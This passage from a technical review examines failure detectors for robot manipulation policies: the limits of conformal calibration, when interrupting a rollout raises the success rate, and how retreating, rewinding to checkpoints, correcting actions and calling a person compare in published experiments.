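Conformal prediction calibrated on successful rollouts limits only the false alarm rate, not the share of failures the detector misses. For example, a detector could ignore the camera and score each rollout with a random number. If its alarm threshold is the 18th smallest score from 19 successful rollouts, it meets a 10% limit on false alarms exactly, but it also catches only 10% of failures.

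Gu and colleagues write that when a score leaves the band, one can declare a failure with "nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this means that the score stays inside the band throughout at least 90% of successful runs, not that the robot has failed with a probability of 90%. The random detector also meets this condition, but its alarms are correct only as often as the policy fails.

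To bound missed errors, the engineer would have to rank the scores of failed rollouts in the same way, but has no record of failures from the owner's kitchen either. Even with such a record, one threshold may not satisfy both limits, as Podolinsky and colleagues found in many of their runs.

### When an interruption helps

Once the detector raises an alarm, the robot can stop, retreat to a safe pose, return to an earlier state or ask a person. Whether any of these improves the success rate depends on more than the detector's accuracy. Suppose the policy fails in a share $p$ of attempts, the detector catches a share $r$ of those failures in time, and the response turns a share $c$ of the caught failures into successes. False alarms interrupt a share $f$ of the successes, and the interruption ruins a share $d$ of those. The success rate then changes by

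$$\Delta = p\,r\,c - (1-p)\,f\,d.$$

With $p = 0.2$, $r = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0.25$, the detector raises the robot's success rate by 6 percentage points. If the response rescues only a tenth of the caught failures ($c = 0.1$), the detector lowers the success rate by 0.4 points. A higher false alarm rate makes the loss larger, which may be why interruptions lowered the success rate of Wong and colleagues' kitchen robot from 40% to 24% on one task.

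The simplest response to an alarm is to stop for good, which means $c = 0$ and $d = 1$ in the formula. This can only reduce the number of completed tasks, so its benefit is in preventing spills and breakages. If two thirds of alarms are correct, stopping is worthwhile when the benefit of a correct stop is more than half the loss from a needless one.

### Retreating to a safe pose

In a simulated pilot on the button task, Yeh and colleagues used the alarm to give the robot another chance. An alarm paused the DCT policy, a fixed routine moved the arm to a point above the centre of the table, and the policy then resumed. They chose this task because errors in it are likely and easy to correct. Every detector used a threshold of 0.9. The success rates are consistent with 360 attempts, 20 in each of 18 unfamiliar rooms, and the last column uses that total to convert them to counts.

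| Detector | Success rate | Standard deviation between rooms | Successes in 360 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.56% | 11.65% | 290 |
| TaskEmbED | 80.56% | 11.65% | 290 |
| LSTMED | 80.28% | 11.60% | 289 |
| DCTED | 71.67% | 20.75% | 258 |
| PrObe | 82.22% | 10.17% | 296 |

PrObe was the only detector that improved the success rate, adding six successful attempts, or 1.7 percentage points. Success rates typically differed between rooms by 10 to 12 points. If the two conditions varied independently, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.6 points, so the gain could easily be chance. A room-by-room comparison might be more sensitive, but Yeh and colleagues report only the averages. Even if the gain is real, it is a net reduction of six from 70 failures.

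DCTED's loss of 32 successes is harder to attribute to chance. Yeh and colleagues suggest that badly timed alarms can spoil attempts that would have succeeded, for instance by making the arm retreat just as it is about to press the button. The spread between rooms also nearly doubled, so the harm was probably concentrated in some rooms.

Using the same threshold for every detector makes the comparison less informative, because a score of 0.9 need not mean the same thing for two detectors. In the main experiment, DCTED's AUROC with this policy and task was 0.731, close to PrObe's 0.751, so DCTED may have ranked rollouts almost as well as PrObe but raised too many alarms at 0.9. TaskEmbED's result is identical to the result without a detector, perhaps because its score rarely reached 0.9. Calibrating every detector to the same false alarm rate would have been a fairer test.

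A retreat also gives the policy no new information. Yeh and colleagues attribute the small gain to this lack of precise guidance in unfamiliar rooms. Trying again may work if the arm missed the button because of its angle of approach, but if the policy's task embedding encodes the wrong bowl, the arm will go to the wrong bowl again.

### Returning to an earlier state

Zheng and colleagues send the arm back to the last point at which the task was going well, rather than to a fixed safe pose, which is the same however far a long task has progressed. Before deployment, they use the vision-language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark safe intermediate moments in the training demonstrations, such as just after the gripper has closed on an object. The policy's encoder turns the frames at those moments into feature vectors, and the system stores the most typical one for each stage as a checkpoint.

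During an attempt, the system compares the current features with every checkpoint and records the arm's position when the match is closest. It raises an alarm when the policy's new action chunk differs too much from its earlier plan for the same steps. The arm then moves straight back to the recorded position, the system deletes the old plan, and the policy starts again. If someone has undone a step, for example by reopening a drawer, the scene again resembles an earlier checkpoint and the arm returns to that checkpoint.

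Zheng and colleagues tested this on six tasks with a real two-armed robot, making 20 attempts per task in each condition. In the disturbed condition, an operator interfered with every attempt until a step visibly failed. They also replaced either the alarm or the method of return.

| Alarm | Return | Undisturbed success | Disturbed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | To a checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |
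| FAIL-Detect | To a checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Rewind-IL | Only until the score has dropped | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Where the arm returned mattered far more than the choice of detector. When the arm backed up only until the score dropped, the robot did hardly better than with no detector, because it restarted on the path that led to the failure. Using FAIL-Detect's alarm with the checkpoints lowered performance by only about 9 points under disturbance.

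Like STAC, the alarm used by Zheng and colleagues relies on disagreement between successive plans, so it is also weak at detecting failures when a policy is consistently wrong. It still caught 92% of failures on average, but only half of those in the towel-folding task. When an operator suddenly moves an object, the policy probably changes its plan abruptly, which is what this alarm detects.

When the arm returns to a checkpoint, the objects in the scene stay as they are. Water may have spilled, or a mug may have rolled out of reach. Zheng and colleagues leave checking the scene before the robot starts again to future work. In their tasks, the path back to the checkpoint was clear. They suggest that in a cluttered space the robot could retrace its recent movements or use a motion planner.

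A retry also does little to help a weak policy. In their simulated tests, Zheng and colleagues excluded tasks that the policy could hardly do, one of which had a 6% success rate, because recovery helps only if the policy can finish from a clean start. If every failure led to one independent retry, a success rate of $q$ would become $1-(1-q)^2$. A 67% success rate would rise to 89%, but a 12% rate, which NaiveDC had at tidying under a shelf, would rise to only 23%.

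Zheng and colleagues trained their real-robot policies on 50 demonstrations per task and do not report results for unfamiliar rooms. The owner's five demonstrations might supply the checkpoints in a kitchen, because the arm positions come from the robot's current attempt. But if the demonstrations show a human hand, the stored features may never match what the robot's camera records.

### Changing an action before it fails

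Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, correct the robot's next action instead of undoing earlier ones. Their monitor checks whether the target object is in view, whether it looks as it did in training, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A small network combines the three into a score $h$ and weights them by stage, because the gripper inevitably hides the object during a grasp. Another network estimates the lowest value that $h$ will reach in the rest of the attempt:

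$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \min\left(h(s_t, a_t),\ \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right).$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ is the proposed action and $\gamma$ is a factor that can discount later steps. If $\gamma = 1$ and $h$ is 0.6 now, 0.4 at the next step and −0.2 at the grasp, then $Q$ is already −0.2, although the current state looks fine. Whenever $Q$ is negative, the monitor nudges the proposed action in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest. If $Q$ is still negative after ten nudges, the monitor halts.

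To learn where the policy fails, Ahmed and Begum built a simulated copy of the workspace from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. They ran about 500 simulated attempts per task, with objects shifted by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30 degrees. About 40% of the attempts failed.

They then tested the monitor on picking a particular sweet out of a cluttered workspace and on putting an object in a bowl. Under similar shifts, the policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of attempts. With the monitor, it succeeded in every attempt, both in 200 simulated attempts per task and in 50 on a real robot. With 50 successes in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence lower bound on the true success rate is 94%. Some of the figures for the policy alone cannot be exact, since 25.0% of 50 attempts would be 12.5.

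These results hold within the range of shifts the monitor was trained on. Ahmed and Begum report that its predictions become unreliable when objects move or turn further than that. In their conference abstract, they describe a set of states from which the policy is "guaranteed to succeed", but in the full paper they call the guarantee empirical rather than formal.

Ahmed and Begum also found that a detector can identify unsafe states accurately and still be of little use for correcting actions. They trained an ordinary classifier to recognise unsafe states, and it reached an AUROC of 0.987. But its score was almost flat across the unsafe region, so it couldn't be used to work out which way to move. Nudging actions by that score led to a safe action only 6.9% of the time, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe. However, the test judged safety by a $Q$ score, which may favour TAIL-Safe because it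 is built around one.

A company could plausibly scan an owner's kitchen in 20 minutes, but it would still need to run hundreds of simulated attempts at the owner's chore and decide which succeeded. The policies in these tests had also learned from 45 demonstrations per task. None of the three criteria covers the destination, so a robot that holds a mug firmly while carrying it to the wrong bowl could score well.

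### Calling a person

A person can tell the robot which bowl the owner meant, information the robot cannot get by retrying or correcting its movement. Gu and colleagues assume that after an alarm the robot either aborts the task or lets a person take over. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a person could correct the robot with spoken or written instructions or by guiding the arm. They caution that researchers have not yet established what resources this requires or how well it works in new places.

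Much of the burden of an alarm is the demand on the owner's attention. Suppose the robot makes 40 attempts a day and fails in eight of them, and the detector catches 80% of failures with a false alarm rate of 10%. If the robot calls the owner after every alarm, it makes nearly ten calls a day, a third of them unnecessary. It could instead retreat and retry after the first alarm, and call only if the retry raises another. If interrupting an attempt does no harm and half of the caught failures succeed on the retry, the robot makes about three calls a day.

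That estimate assumes that false alarms happen at random. If a new tablecloth caused the first one, it will probably cause another on the retry, and the owner will get a call even though the robot was working correctly. A retry is also likely to repeat a mistake such as choosing the wrong bowl, so the owner should get a call straight away in that case. But few of the detectors identify the kind of error, and VLA-TuG, which is designed to, did little better than chance on unseen tasks.

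The timing of the call also matters, because people take longer to respond than the fraction of a second an arm needs to brake. A robot holding a mug above a bowl can safely wait for minutes, so asking just before it lets go only causes a delay. Once a robot has started to pour, it can't wait for an answer, so it would have to ask before it tips the jug.
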